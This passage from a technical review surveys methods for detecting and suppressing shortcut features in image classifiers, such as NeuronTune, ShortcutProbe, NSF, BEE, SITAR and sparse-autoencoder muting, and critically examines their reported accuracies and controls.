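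| Average accuracy | 90.3% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.8% | 93.9% |

Only complete suppression helped, as expected, since a linear layer can compensate for a factor of 0.2 by making the weight five times as large. The last column also separates the effect of suppression from that of the additional data. Refitting on validation images without suppression already gives 73.0%, so suppression adds 14 points in this set-up, half as much as when the last layer is refitted on the training set.

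NeuronTune also improved a smaller network, ResNet-18, trained on nine broad classes of ImageNet photographs. Its accuracy rose from 90.8% to 93.7%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because they fool ordinary classifiers, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 37.3%. With nine classes, the zero threshold would remove almost every irrelevant dimension if the scores were independent. Since accuracy still rose, either the scores are strongly related across classes, or a small part of the embedding is enough for this task.

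These ablations compare suppressing the selected dimensions with suppressing none, but not with suppressing the same number chosen at random. Removing many dimensions simplifies the last layer, and that alone might reduce its reliance on shortcuts. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence that the whole procedure works than that the score picks the right dimensions.

### ShortcutProbe

In *ShortcutProbe*, the same researchers (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) look for directions instead of single dimensions. They assume that images from different classes probably share a feature if the network gives them the same prediction. If the network classifies both a duck on a lake and a sparrow by a lake as "waterbird", the lake is a plausible reason.

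ShortcutProbe learns a small number of directions, K, that capture what such images have in common. The directions form the columns of a matrix A, and together they span a subspace of the embedding. The method projects each embedding v onto this subspace:

s = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ v

The projection keeps the part of the embedding that lies along the learned directions and discards the rest. For example, if A contains only the direction (0, 1), the embedding (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Training adjusts A until the network's last layer, which stays fixed at this stage, predicts "waterbird" from the projections of both the duck and the sparrow. A penalty keeps each projection close to the original embedding, so that it still describes the image.

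The method then refits the last layer to minimise

λ × (error on full embeddings) / (error on projections)

The constant λ multiplies the whole ratio, so it does not change the balance between the two errors. The ratio is small when the last layer classifies the full embeddings correctly but misclassifies the projections, so refitting discourages the layer from using the shared features.

Zheng and colleagues sort the images in half of the validation set by the network's loss, separately for each class. They treat the higher-loss half of each class as stand-ins for errors and keep the images with the most confident predictions in each half. The method can therefore be used even if the network classifies every image correctly. But a correctly classified image can have a high loss because it is blurred or shows an unusual bird, so the stand-ins may not reveal a shortcut. ShortcutProbe barely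 improved on the original Waterbirds network when it used images from the training set, which the network had mostly classified correctly.

With validation images, worst-group accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds and from 45.6% to 83.4% on CelebA. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays grouped by diagnosis, race and sex, it rose from 22.0% to 75.0%. Last-layer retraining with class labels alone reached 90.3%, 72.2% and 72.7% on the three datasets, in that order, so the learned subspace made a large difference only on CelebA.

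To see what the method had learned, Zheng and colleagues found the five images whose projections were most similar to each direction. On Waterbirds, one direction corresponded to land backgrounds and the other to water. On CelebA, the two directions corresponded to men and women. These match the known shortcuts, but any other pair of directions spanning the same plane would give identical projections, so the training objective does not explain why each direction should have a separate meaning.

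ShortcutProbe includes the random control that NeuronTune lacks. On CheXpert, retraining with a random, untrained subspace still improved worst-group accuracy compared with leaving out the penalty. Part of the benefit therefore comes from making the last layer depend less on an arbitrary part of the embedding, whether or not that part contains a shortcut.

### Images far from their own class

Li, Liu and colleagues, in *Let Samples Speak* (2025), identify exceptional images by their position in the embedding instead of by the network's predictions. They observe that a strong shortcut spreads the images of a class apart. Most waterbirds form a cluster on water, while the few on land lie closer to the landbirds. Their method, Neutralizing Spurious Features (NSF), has four steps:

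1. Average the embeddings of each class to find its centre, and assign each image to a minority group if it is closer to the centre of another class than to its own.
2. Calculate the average embedding of the minority group and of the remaining images, and take the midpoint as the unbiased centre of the class.
3. Learn one scaling factor and one offset per dimension, shared by all classes, that move the images towards the unbiased centre of their class.
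4. Refit the last layer on the rescaled embeddings, drawing equally from the minority and majority images.

The midpoint in step 2 weights both groups equally. Suppose a dimension for water has an average activation of 2.0 for the majority of waterbirds and 0.2 for the minority. The ordinary average is close to 2.0 because the majority is much larger, but the midpoint is 1.1. If the midpoint for landbirds is also about 1.1, the dimension no longer distinguishes the classes, and step 3 can shrink its variation towards zero.

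Li and colleagues prove for a simple two-class model that step 1 separates the groups exactly if the shortcut is strong enough. Let B be the strength of the shortcut relative to the object feature, and ρ the share of images in which it agrees with the class. The condition is

(2ρ − 1) B² > 1

The method can detect a shortcut only if some images cross over to the other centre. For this to happen, the shortcut must be about 5% stronger than the object feature when ρ = 0.95, and 41% stronger when ρ = 0.75. Li and colleagues acknowledge that weaker biases may limit the method's use.

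This approach still relies on mistakes, but those of a different classifier. If an image is closer to the wrong centre, a classifier that uses only distances to the centres would get it wrong. NSF can therefore find exceptional images that the network's own last layer classifies correctly.

| Method | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuronTune | 72.6% | 92.2% | 47.2% | 83.1% |
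| ShortcutProbe | 80.3% | 90.8% | 45.6% | 83.4% |
| NSF | 72.6% | 91.1% | 47.2% | 84.3% |

The three methods reach similar worst-group accuracies, although they select different things. Their improvements are harder to compare because NeuronTune and NSF report identical starting values for both datasets. These values probably come from an earlier publication, not from the networks that the researchers corrected.

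Li and colleagues also tested the parts of their method separately on Waterbirds. Worst-group accuracy was 87.9% with rescaling alone, 86.9% with balanced sampling alone, and 91.4% with both. It was only 74.0% when they replaced the two groups in step 2 with random images, so the grouping contains useful information.

In another check, they discarded between 55% and 95% of the dimensions, either at random or starting with those that had the smallest scaling factors. Accuracy remained higher when they discarded the dimensions with small factors than when they discarded dimensions at random. This is better evidence for the selection than NeuronTune provides, because it includes a random control. However, the method shrinks both shortcuts and irrelevant noise, so a small factor does not show that a dimension represents a shortcut.

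On Waterbirds, the heatmaps moved from the background to the bird, as intended. The CelebA heatmaps are confusing. They moved from the hair to the face, and Li and colleagues describe hair colour as the bias that the method removed, but in the usual CelebA task hair colour is what the network should recognise. The heatmaps make sense only if they come from a second experiment in which the network classified gender and hair colour was the bias.

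### When the network makes no mistakes

These methods all need some images in which the shortcut doesn't match the class. If every waterbird in the training and validation sets is on water, and every landbird is on land, NeuronTune may have no misclassified images from which to calculate a median. Singla and Feizi saw the same weakness in Barlow.

*Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024) proposes looking for the shortcut in the last layer's weights. Its method, BEE, requires a model such as CLIP, which embeds pictures and text in the same space, so BEE can compare a class's weights with the embedding of a word.

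1. Set the weights for each class to the text embedding of its name, such as "fire truck".
2. Train this last layer on the labelled images. The weights drift away from the class names towards whatever helps to predict the classes in the training data.
3. Generate captions for the training images, extract key phrases from them, and use a language model and a dictionary database to remove phrases that refer to a class.
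4. Rank the remaining phrases for each class by how much more similar they are to its weights than to those of the least similar class.

score of phrase c for class k = w_k · c − smallest value of w_k′ · c over all classes k′

A cut-off rule then selects the highest-ranked phrases automatically. For waterbirds, these included "water", "lake" and "boat", and for landbirds, "forest" and "bamboo". BEE selected no phrases for blond people. Păduraru and colleagues consider this correct because feminine features do not push the model towards either hair colour.

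The score uses the final weights without subtracting the starting ones, so it does not measure the drift. Suppose the similarity between "firemen" and the weights for "fire truck" is 0.30 after training. It may have been 0.28 beforehand because the two expressions have related meanings. BEE would rank the phrase as highly as one whose similarity had risen from 0 to 0.30. Păduraru and colleagues say they cannot formally distinguish between shortcuts that come from the new training data and those already in CLIP.

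To test whether the selected phrases describe real shortcuts, they used an image generator to make 1,000 pictures of an ImageNet animal alone and 1,000 of the same animal with the suspected shortcut. They checked by hand that the pictures matched the descriptions. The table shows how a CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet classified them.

| Animal and added shortcut | Correct, animal alone | Correct, with shortcut | Predicted as the shortcut's class |
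|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl, with firemen | 100.0% | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
| Bernese mountain dog, with shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |
| Mexican hairless dog, with a man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% (crossword) |

The firemen account for almost all the errors on peafowl. But in the pictures with shrimp, about half of the predictions were neither the dog nor the lobster, so a crowded scene or another object must also have misled the network. Comparing these results with pictures of the same dog beside an unrelated object would show how much of the drop is due to the shortcut.

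The phrases also affected networks unconnected to CLIP. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 100% of the peafowl shown alone but only 30.1% of those shown with firemen. This suggests that the association comes at least partly from ImageNet, where firemen often appear with fire trucks.

Păduraru and colleagues then removed all the exceptional groups, such as waterbirds on land, which left error-based methods without the examples they need. They trained a last layer on CLIP embeddings and added a penalty when a phrase selected by BEE was more similar to the weights of one class than to those of another. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the normal test sets.

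| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.2% | 9.6% |
| Sagawa and colleagues' group method | 38.9% | 8.1% |
| Penalty for random phrases | 46.6% | 9.4% |
| Penalty for BEE's phrases | 57.9% | 10.4% |

On Waterbirds, BEE's phrases raised accuracy by almost 15 points, and random phrases by only 3. The weights therefore contain information about a shortcut that has never caused an error in the available data. But without counterexamples, correcting a shortcut is evidently harder than finding it. Accuracy on Waterbirds reached only 57.9%, far below the 92% that NeuronTune reached with exceptional images in its validation set, and the improvement on CelebA was less than one point.

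BEE identifies phrases rather than individual dimensions. The embedding of "firemen" is a direction in CLIP's space that combines many dimensions, and an ordinary ResNet-50 has no text embeddings for finding the corresponding direction. BEE can also miss anything the captions leave out, such as a slight blur or the image contrast typical of one hospital. Unlike NeuronTune, however, it lets a user check shortcuts that people can name, by reading the phrase and deciding whether the network should be using it.

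## Learning new dimensions with autoencoders

The methods so far keep the network's own dimensions or, like PCA, combine them by a fixed rule. If a dimension mixes feathers with water, researchers can instead train a second network, called an autoencoder, to learn dimensions that separate the two. Its encoder turns the input into a list of numbers, and its decoder reconstructs the input from that list. The autoencoder is trained to make this reconstruction accurate, so it needs no labels.

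An autoencoder can reconstruct its input accurately from numbers that have no clear meaning, so researchers add a constraint. A variational autoencoder uses a short list of numbers and is trained to make them vary independently. In a sparse autoencoder, the list is very long, but only a few numbers can be above zero at a time.

### A shortcut detector for datasets

Müller, Roschmann and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcut Detection with Variational Autoencoders*, trained variational autoencoders on pictures, not on a classifier's embedding. Their lists had only 10 or 32 numbers, called latent dimensions. For each picture, the encoder gives a mean and a standard deviation for every latent dimension, and the decoder receives a random value from that distribution. Training minimises

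reconstruction error + β × (divergence of these distributions from a standard normal distribution)

The dimensions of the standard normal distribution used here are independent. A larger β therefore encourages the encoder to put separate properties, such as brightness and orientation, into separate dimensions.

The detector then looks for latent dimensions that are related to the class:

1. Collect the means of each latent dimension for all pictures of each class. Measure how far apart the distributions of every two classes are, and keep the largest distance.
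2. Freeze the encoder, train a linear classifier on the latent dimensions, and add up the absolute values of each dimension's weights over all classes.
3. Show a person the three dimensions that rank highest on these scores.

The distance in step 1 is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount one class's values would have to shift to match the other's. If two classes have distributions of the same shape, centred on 0.2 and 1.4, the distance is 1.2.

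To see what a latent dimension represents, the person watches how the decoded image changes as that dimension moves from its lowest to its highest value in the dataset and the others stay fixed. For photographs of lemons, one dimension changed the zoom. Bad lemons tended to be photographed from closer up than good ones, and Müller and colleagues believe they were the first to report this shortcut.

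| Dataset | Shortcut | Rank by distance | Rank by weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | background | 2 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| CelebA | gender | 3 of 32 | 3 of 32 |
| COVID-19 X-rays | patient's position | 1 of 32 | 2 of 32 |
| Lemon quality | zoom level | 1 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

The detector also ranked the shortcut first or second in a dataset of coloured digits and one of voice recordings. Müller and colleagues conclude that a person needs to check only the top three dimensions. But they derived this number from the same six datasets, and they already knew most of the shortcuts. They also did not test a dataset without a shortcut, so their results don't show how often a person would see one that isn't there.

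Unlike heatmaps, the redrawn pictures can reveal properties that have no specific location in the image. When Müller and colleagues made heatmaps for an ordinary CelebA classifier, these covered the hair, forehead and eyes, and none made the gender shortcut obvious. But 32 numbers can describe only the coarse properties of a picture, so a small metal token on an X-ray would probably be lost. The detector finds correlations that a classifier could use, but it doesn't examine any classifier, so someone still has to test whether a particular one uses them.

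### Making a classifier insensitive to suspect dimensions

Pal, Varshney and Rai (2025), in *Shortcut Invariance*, leave out the person. Their method, SITAR, assumes that in a well-separated latent space, shortcut dimensions correlate more strongly with the label than object dimensions do. It trains a variational autoencoder and a classifier together, and adds random noise to each latent dimension in proportion to its correlation with the label:

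v_j = |correlation between latent dimension j and the label|

z̄_j = z_j + α · v_j · e_j

Here z_j is the latent value, e_j is standard normal noise, and α sets the overall amount of noise. The classifier f has to predict the label from the noisy values z̄. A second term, λ‖f(z) − f(z̄)‖², penalises f if the noise changes its output.

The effect is easiest to see for a linear classifier with weights w_j. The noise changes its output by α Σ v_j w_j e_j, and the average square of this change is

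α² Σ v_j² w_j²

The second term therefore penalises large weights in proportion to the square of the correlation. A dimension with a correlation of 0.8 receives 64 times the penalty of one with a correlation of 0.1. Pal and colleagues prove a similar result for nonlinear classifiers when the noise is small. The classifier can still use a suspect dimension, but with a larger penalty.

The first test of SITAR used coloured digits, where the label was "low" for 0–4 and "high" for 5–9, with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. Colour agreed with the label in 90% of the training images and 10% of the test images. Varying the latent dimension with the highest correlation, about 0.72, changed the colour and largely preserved the shape. SITAR reached 71.5% accuracy on the test images, compared with 27.3% for ordinary training and a best possible score of 75% from shape alone. Adding the same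 amount of noise to every dimension did not help, and neither did SITAR when β was so small that colour was spread over many dimensions.

The table shows worst-group accuracy on photographs. In the first three rows, the autoencoder worked on pixels and the training set had no exceptions, such as waterbirds on land. In the last two, it worked on ResNet-50 embeddings and the training set was the standard one.

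| Task | Ordinary training | SITAR |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, no exceptions | 23.9% | 31.0% |
| CelebA hair colour, no exceptions | 27.5% | 58.9% |
| CelebA attractiveness (shortcut: smiling), no exceptions | 15.3% | 61.0% |
| Waterbirds, from embeddings | 72.6% | 87.3% |
| CelebA hair colour, from embeddings | 47.2% | 81.1% |

In the version of Waterbirds without exceptions, background and class always agree. Pal and colleagues attribute the low score on this version to the background, which covers much of the picture and is hard to separate out when working from pixels. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) reports more than 90% under the same conditions, using vision-language models and an additional pre-training stage.

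The last two rows have the same starting values as NeuronTune and NSF, so the improvements may again be measured against somebody else's network. Pal and colleagues describe the ResNet-50 as frozen in one place and fine-tuned in another. If they fine-tuned it, some of the improvement could come from changes to the embedding.

SITAR has a smaller effect on shortcuts that are hard to see. It raised accuracy from 81.6% to 83.3% on microscope slides of tissue from hospitals that were not in the training data. This 1.7-point gain is smaller than the standard deviation between SITAR's runs, which was 2.1 points.

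### When the most predictive dimension is the object

Both methods treat the dimensions that best predict the label as possible shortcuts. In a good dataset, these should be the dimensions that represent the object. In an X-ray, for example, signs of disease in the lungs should best predict the diagnosis. A person who sees the lungs change in the redrawn pictures can keep that dimension, but SITAR would add the most noise to it.

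The coloured digits avoid this problem by design. With a quarter of the labels flipped, even a perfect shape dimension would have a correlation of only about 0.5 with the label, while a perfect colour dimension would reach about 0.8. The problem remains in the standard photographs. The group sizes in the Waterbirds training set imply that a perfect background dimension would have a correlation of 0.87 with the class, while a perfect dimension for the kind of bird would have a correlation of 1. In CelebA, the correlation between gender and blond hair is only about 0.31, so a dimension for hair colour could easily exceed it. In Müller and colleagues' results, two other dimensions ranked above gender on each score.

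The methods can still work because autoencoders rarely encode the object so neatly. Training for reconstruction favours features that affect many pixels, such as a lake or the colour of a digit. A duck and a sparrow differ in a few small details, which the encoder may spread over many dimensions or leave out. The ranking therefore depends on the autoencoder representing the object less cleanly than the shortcut. If the autoencoder represented the object better, the methods would be more likely to flag the object as a shortcut.

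Pal and colleagues measured how much accuracy a false alarm loses by making colour unrelated to the label in the digits. Accuracy on images like those in training fell from 74.4% with ordinary training to 68.8% with SITAR. This loss is tolerable, but it is almost a quarter of the ordinary classifier's gain over guessing, which gives 50%. The digits' shape was spread over several dimensions, which spread the noise too. The loss could have been larger if a single dimension had held the shape.

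A person cannot always prevent this error either. In the COVID-19 X-rays, the dimension that moved the patient closer to the scanner also changed the appearance of the lungs. Müller and colleagues could still recognise the shortcut, but suppressing this dimension would also suppress medical evidence.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually takes a network's activations as its input, so it describes what that network has computed. Its list is longer than the embedding, and each entry is called a unit here. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, give the standard form:

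encoder: f = ReLU(W_enc(v − b) + c)

decoder: v̂ = W_dec f + b

training: minimise ‖v − v̂‖² + λ Σ f_i

Here v is the original activation vector, v̂ is its reconstruction, and f lists the activations of the units. Training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constants b and c. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The penalty λ Σ f_i pushes activations toward zero, so most units stay at zero for any one input. A common variant, the TopK SAE, has no such penalty. It keeps the k largest values and sets the others to zero.

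Each unit has a direction d_i, its column in W_dec, so the reconstruction is a sum of directions:

v̂ = b + Σ f_i d_i

Suppose a two-dimensional embedding is (2.3, 1.6) and b is zero. A unit for birds has direction (0.6, 0.8) and activation 2, and a unit for water has direction (1, 0) and activation 1. Together they give (1.2, 1.6) + (1, 0) = (2.2, 1.6), which leaves an error of (0.1, 0). The first dimension of the embedding mixes bird and water, so setting it to zero would damage both. Setting the water unit to zero gives (1.2, 1.6) and leaves the bird component unchanged.

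Stevens and colleagues then add the error back, which gives (1.3, 1.6). The result is the original embedding minus the water unit's contribution, and the part the SAE failed to reconstruct is unchanged.

People find SAE units easier to interpret than the original dimensions. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), the researchers and 16 non-experts rated pictures of both without knowing which was which. Both groups rated the SAE units clearly more interpretable in every layer. This supports using SAEs for inspection, but an interpretable unit may still have little influence on the prediction.

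### Muting the units that follow the shortcut

Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues (2026), in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*, use an SAE to correct a trained classifier without changing its weights:

1. Train an SAE on the embeddings of the training images.
2. Label a small set of images by whether they contain the shortcut (1) or not (0).
3. Calculate the correlation between each unit's activation and these labels.
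4. Set the 1% of units with the highest correlations to zero, decode the rest, and pass the result to the original last layer.

This ranking uses shortcut labels instead of class labels. The labelled set contains the same number of images from every group, so the shortcut is independent of the class, and a unit that represents the object should not correlate with the shortcut. The method avoids the main weakness of the variational approach, but someone has to know the shortcut beforehand.

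Ahsan and colleagues tested two networks, ResNet-50 and the older AlexNet. Besides Waterbirds, they used ISIC, a collection of skin tumour photographs in which half of the benign cases but only 0.5% of the malignant ones show a coloured bandage. The table compares muting with last-layer retraining, using either 25 or 200 labelled images per group.

| Data and network | Original | Retraining, 25 | Muting, 25 | Retraining, 200 | Muting, 200 |
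|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, ResNet-50 | 33.5% | 20.6% | 74.9% | 73.0% | 74.8% |
| ISIC, AlexNet | 38.6% | 47.0% | 52.8% | 66.1% | 58.9% |
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 67.9% | 78.4% | 83.3% | 83.4% | 83.6% |
| Waterbirds, AlexNet | 20.2% | 58.4% | 41.2% | 57.0% | 50.3% |

Muting has the greatest advantage over retraining when labels are scarce and the network is a ResNet-50. With more labels, muting hardly improves on this network, while retraining catches up or nearly catches up. With AlexNet on Waterbirds, muting is worse than retraining at both sizes, perhaps because AlexNet's embedding contains less information about the bird that the classifier could use once the background information is removed.

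Labels from a single class were almost enough. With 25 waterbirds on each background and no landbirds, ResNet-50 reached 81.8%. On ISIC, 50 benign tumours, half with a bandage, gave 74.3%. This is useful in medicine, where examples of one class with the shortcut may be very rare.

The evidence that muting picks the right units is weaker. With 100 labelled images, about one in 40 irrelevant units has a correlation above 0.2 by chance, so the muted 1% may include some of these. On Waterbirds with ResNet-50, accuracy rose sharply as the first units were muted, then stayed level until more than 70% of the units were muted. Ahsan and colleagues take this as a sign that shortcut and object are stably separated, but it could also mean that most units hardly affect the classifier. Results for muting random units would help to decide between these explanations, but the paper gives none.

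### CLIP, layer by layer

In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) looked for shortcuts in all twelve layers of CLIP's image network, a vision transformer. It cuts a picture into patches and keeps a list of 768 numbers for each patch, which it updates at each layer. Their sparse autoencoders expanded each list to 49,152 units. CLIP assigned each picture to the class whose description fitted it best, without any training on the task.

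They split the training images by whether the shortcut was present. In each layer, they set to zero the units whose average activation was higher with the shortcut than without it by at least a threshold τ. They chose τ on a validation set in two ways. In the strict version, τ had to give both the best overall accuracy and the best worst-group accuracy. The relaxed version prioritised worst-group accuracy and allowed accuracy in the other groups to fall by up to four points. The method therefore needs a shortcut label for every training image, as well as group labels for validation.

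In their version of CelebA, the network has to recognise gender, and blond hair is the shortcut. This is the reverse of the usual task. The table gives worst-group accuracy for the best layer, with layers numbered from 0 to 11.

| What was set to zero | CelebA | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.8% | 22.4% |
| Selected SAE units, strict | 81.1% (layers 7 and 8) | 24.6% (layer 2) |
| Selected SAE units, relaxed | 86.7% (layer 9) | 36.6% (layer 5) |
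| Selected original dimensions, relaxed | 80.6% (layer 1) | 22.4% |
| Random SAE units, relaxed | 78.9% (layer 9) | 22.6% |

The two controls in the last rows make the results stronger evidence for the selection than a gain in accuracy alone would be. Random units had almost no effect, and the original dimensions had less effect than SAE units. But the gains under the strict rule are tiny. If the worst group in CelebA is the 180 blond men in the test set, which fits the published percentages, the improvement is six more pictures classified correctly. The table also shows the best of twelve layers and several SAEs, some of which would look slightly better by luck.

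Joseph and colleagues suggest that backgrounds are easier to isolate in early layers, before the network mixes them with other features, and that local features such as hair are easier to isolate in later layers. They tested only one dataset of each type, so this is still a guess.

The way they select units may also explain why Waterbirds improved so little. In its standard training set, most pictures with water also show a waterbird. A unit for webbed feet is therefore more active on pictures with water and can pass the threshold. Similarly, most blond people in CelebA are women, so the rule can select units for gender, which the network is supposed to recognise. The search for τ limits this problem by rejecting thresholds that lower accuracy too much, but a balanced sample like Ahsan and colleagues' would remove the cause.

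Joseph and colleagues also amplified units one at a time and counted how many of 5,000 words this could make CLIP favour. A quarter of the SAE units in the last layer covered about 550 words, and a quarter of the original dimensions covered about 50. The SAE thus covered eleven times as many words, but it has 64 times as many units. Most units had little effect on the output by themselves.

### One unit for each of seven ImageNet classes

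The residual replacement model uses shortcuts from Neuhaus and colleagues. It replaces the activations between layers of a vision transformer trained on ImageNet with the units of a TopK SAE, plus the part the SAE could not reconstruct. For a given picture, it estimates which units influenced the prediction and how they are connected across layers, keeping the three most important units in each layer.

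The researchers built such a diagram for one picture from each of seven classes with a known shortcut. They looked through each diagram, picked one shortcut unit by hand, and switched it off. All seven units were in layer 9, near the end of the network:

| Class | What the unit responds to |
|---|---|
| Hummingbird | bird feeder |
| Freight car | graffiti |
| Koala | eucalyptus |
| Fireboat | water jet |
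| Hard disc | label |
| Gondola | houses or river |
| Racket | tennis court or player |

They measured the effect with the AUC from Neuhaus and colleagues, which tests whether the network is more confident about photographs of the object than about photographs of the shortcut alone. The average AUC rose from 0.854 to 0.904. SpuFix, which uses all training images of a class, reached 0.917, so a single unit found in a single picture achieved about four fifths of SpuFix's improvement. The unit for graffiti evidently responds to graffiti in other pictures too.

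Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%, or by about 50 of the 50,000 validation images. But the seven classes contribute just 350 images, so if most of those 50 belonged to them, their accuracy would have fallen considerably. Only separate accuracies for the seven classes could rule this out.

The method needs no shortcut labels for individual images, but the researchers knew which shortcut they were looking for. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* therefore shows that an SAE can isolate a known shortcut in a usable form. It does not show how often a person would find an unknown shortcut in such a diagram.

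### What the reconstruction leaves out

No SAE reproduces its input exactly, and a closer match usually requires more active units. In one part of layer 5 of CLIP, Joseph and colleagues' SAE left 23% of the variance unexplained with an average of 368 active units. A sparsity penalty one tenth as strong reduced this to 2%, but 1,841 units were active at a time, which makes it much harder to say what each contributes. Their TopK SAEs with 64 active units left between 17% and 32% unexplained, depending on the layer. The residual replacement model used only SAEs that left less than 15% unexplained.

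The effect of the SAE's reconstruction error depends on how the embedding is edited. Ahsan and colleagues pass the decoded embedding to the classifier, so the classifier loses anything the SAE fails to reconstruct, including details of the object. Some of the change in accuracy could come from this loss rather than from muting. Stevens and colleagues add the error back, which keeps these details. But it also keeps any trace of the shortcut in the error, which the classifier can still use.

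### Whether another SAE would find the same units

The number of units chosen for an SAE affects what each unit means. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs of different sizes on language models and found that larger ones contained units for information that smaller ones had missed. It also used a separate technique to break single units into parts, such as "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If image networks behave the same way, one SAE may have a single unit for water while another has separate units for waves, lakes and reflections. Muting the waves unit would then leave the other two active.

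Even two SAEs of the same size differ if training starts from different random values. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, measured how much this matters for edits to two vision transformers, DINOv2 and SigLIP. The test has three steps:

1. Train five SAEs on the same layer, and match each unit in one SAE with the unit in another whose direction is most similar, using every unit only once.
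2. Remove the unit from the network's activations and record how the final output changes. Do the same with its match.
3. Count the pair as equivalent if the difference between the two changes is at most half as large as the first change.

| Network and layer | Units per SAE | Equivalent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% |

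When Li shuffled the matches, none of the pairs was equivalent, so these shares are far above chance. But in the first two settings, switching off a unit would usually have a noticeably different effect from switching off its counterpart in another SAE. The number of units seems to matter a great deal. For layer 11 of DINOv2, on which Li had developed the test, only 41% of pairs were equivalent with 6,144 units. Smaller SAEs may thus be more reproducible but miss patterns that larger ones capture.

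Li tested whether a unit in one SAE might correspond to several in another by fitting each unit in the first as a weighted sum of all units in the second. This raised the number of equivalent pairs only slightly, from 1,790 to 1,852 of 2,560 in the best setting. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They found that units that don't reappear have little individual effect, and that groups of them span nearly the same subspace each time. Both findings can be true, because two SAEs can cover the same subspace but divide it into units that are active on different inputs.

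Removing a shortcut may only require the group of units as a whole to be reproducible. Ahsan and colleagues repeated their procedure, including the SAE training, with three random starts. With 25 labels per group, worst-group accuracy for ResNet-50 on Waterbirds had a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. The residual replacement model switches off a single unit per class, so it depends much more on that unit reappearing when the SAE is retrained.

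### Who decides which units are shortcuts

An SAE reduces the mixing of patterns, but it does not show which patterns belong to the object and which are shortcuts. The methods of Ahsan and colleagues and Joseph and colleagues need labelled examples of a shortcut that is already suspected. If no shortcut is suspected yet, someone has to inspect the units, which far outnumber the dimensions of the embedding. For the residual replacement model, the researchers described about 6,600 units by hand, only 200 per layer across three networks.

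Labels are easy to get if a computer can add the shortcut to a picture. CLIP tends to classify a photograph by any word written on it, so Joseph and colleagues pasted misleading words onto ImageNet pictures and compared the units' activations with and without the words. They then switched off 495 of the 49,152 units in the last layer. Accuracy on three collections of photographs with misleading words rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67%, and from 54% to 79%, while accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures fell by 0.7 points. The same approach would work for bandages or metal tokens, but it would hardly work for gender or a patient's position.

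A model can also make this judgment. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model to act as an auditor and classify which units of an SAE for chest X-rays represent spurious cues, such as chest drains.

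## Whether shortcuts and objects occupy separate dimensions

Switching off a dimension removes a shortcut cleanly only if the network does not also need that dimension to recognise the object. NeuronTune's developers expected most dimensions to be mixtures, and researchers train sparse autoencoders because they expect the same. In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations* (2023), Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues used Waterbirds to test whether shortcuts and objects occupy separate dimensions. Their conditions were unusually favourable because they knew the background of every training picture and could identify the bird's pixels with an automatic segmentation tool.

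### Keeping the dimensions that respond to the bird

Darbinyan and colleagues used three networks that had learned from other images, and left their embeddings unchanged. These were ResNet-50, RegNetY (another convolutional network, with 7,392 dimensions) and DINOv2 (a vision transformer with 768). For each dimension and picture, they estimated how much every pixel influenced the activation, then compared the bird with the background:

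score of dimension i = average |a_i| over bird pixels − average |a_i| over background pixels

Here a_i is a pixel's influence on dimension i, and taking the absolute value means that raising and lowering the activation count equally. The final score is the average over all training pictures. A high score means the dimension responds more to the bird, although the researchers confusingly call the score "spuriousness".

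They then kept only the highest-scoring dimensions and trained a linear classifier on the ordinary, unbalanced training set. If the selection had removed all information about the background, the classifier could not have used the background, however strongly it correlated with the label.

For ResNet-50, keeping the top 100 of 2,048 dimensions raised worst-group accuracy from 60.2% to 67.7%. Selection helped as long as it kept no more than about 260 dimensions. Classifiers trained on all dimensions with pictures from the balanced test set reached 82.9%, so keeping the top 100 closed only a third of the gap between 60.2% and 82.9%.

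Some of the shortfall may come from the score, which compares averages per pixel. Suppose the bird covers a fifth of the picture, and the average influence per pixel is 0.5 for the bird and 0.2 for the background. The score is the difference, 0.3, but the background still accounts for more than 60% of the total influence because it covers four times as many pixels. A dimension can therefore rank near the top and still carry a lot of information about the background.

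### Rotating the axes

In a second experiment, Darbinyan and colleagues tested whether the original dimensions separate bird from background better than arbitrary ones. They rotated the embedding at random, which makes each new dimension a mixture of all the original ones without losing information. They then recalculated the scores and selected the top dimensions again.

Selection worked clearly worse after the rotation when keeping 250 or fewer dimensions with ResNet-50, and 150 or fewer with RegNetY. The original axes of these two networks therefore separate bird and background to some extent. The comparison also rules out a simpler explanation for ResNet-50's improvement, that any small set of dimensions would have helped.

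With DINOv2, by contrast, keeping the top 100 dimensions lowered worst-group accuracy from 88.5% to 79.8%, and rotation made much less difference. The scores also varied less across dimensions, so few dimensions stood out as belonging to either the bird or the background.

### Splitting the embedding with a linear autoencoder

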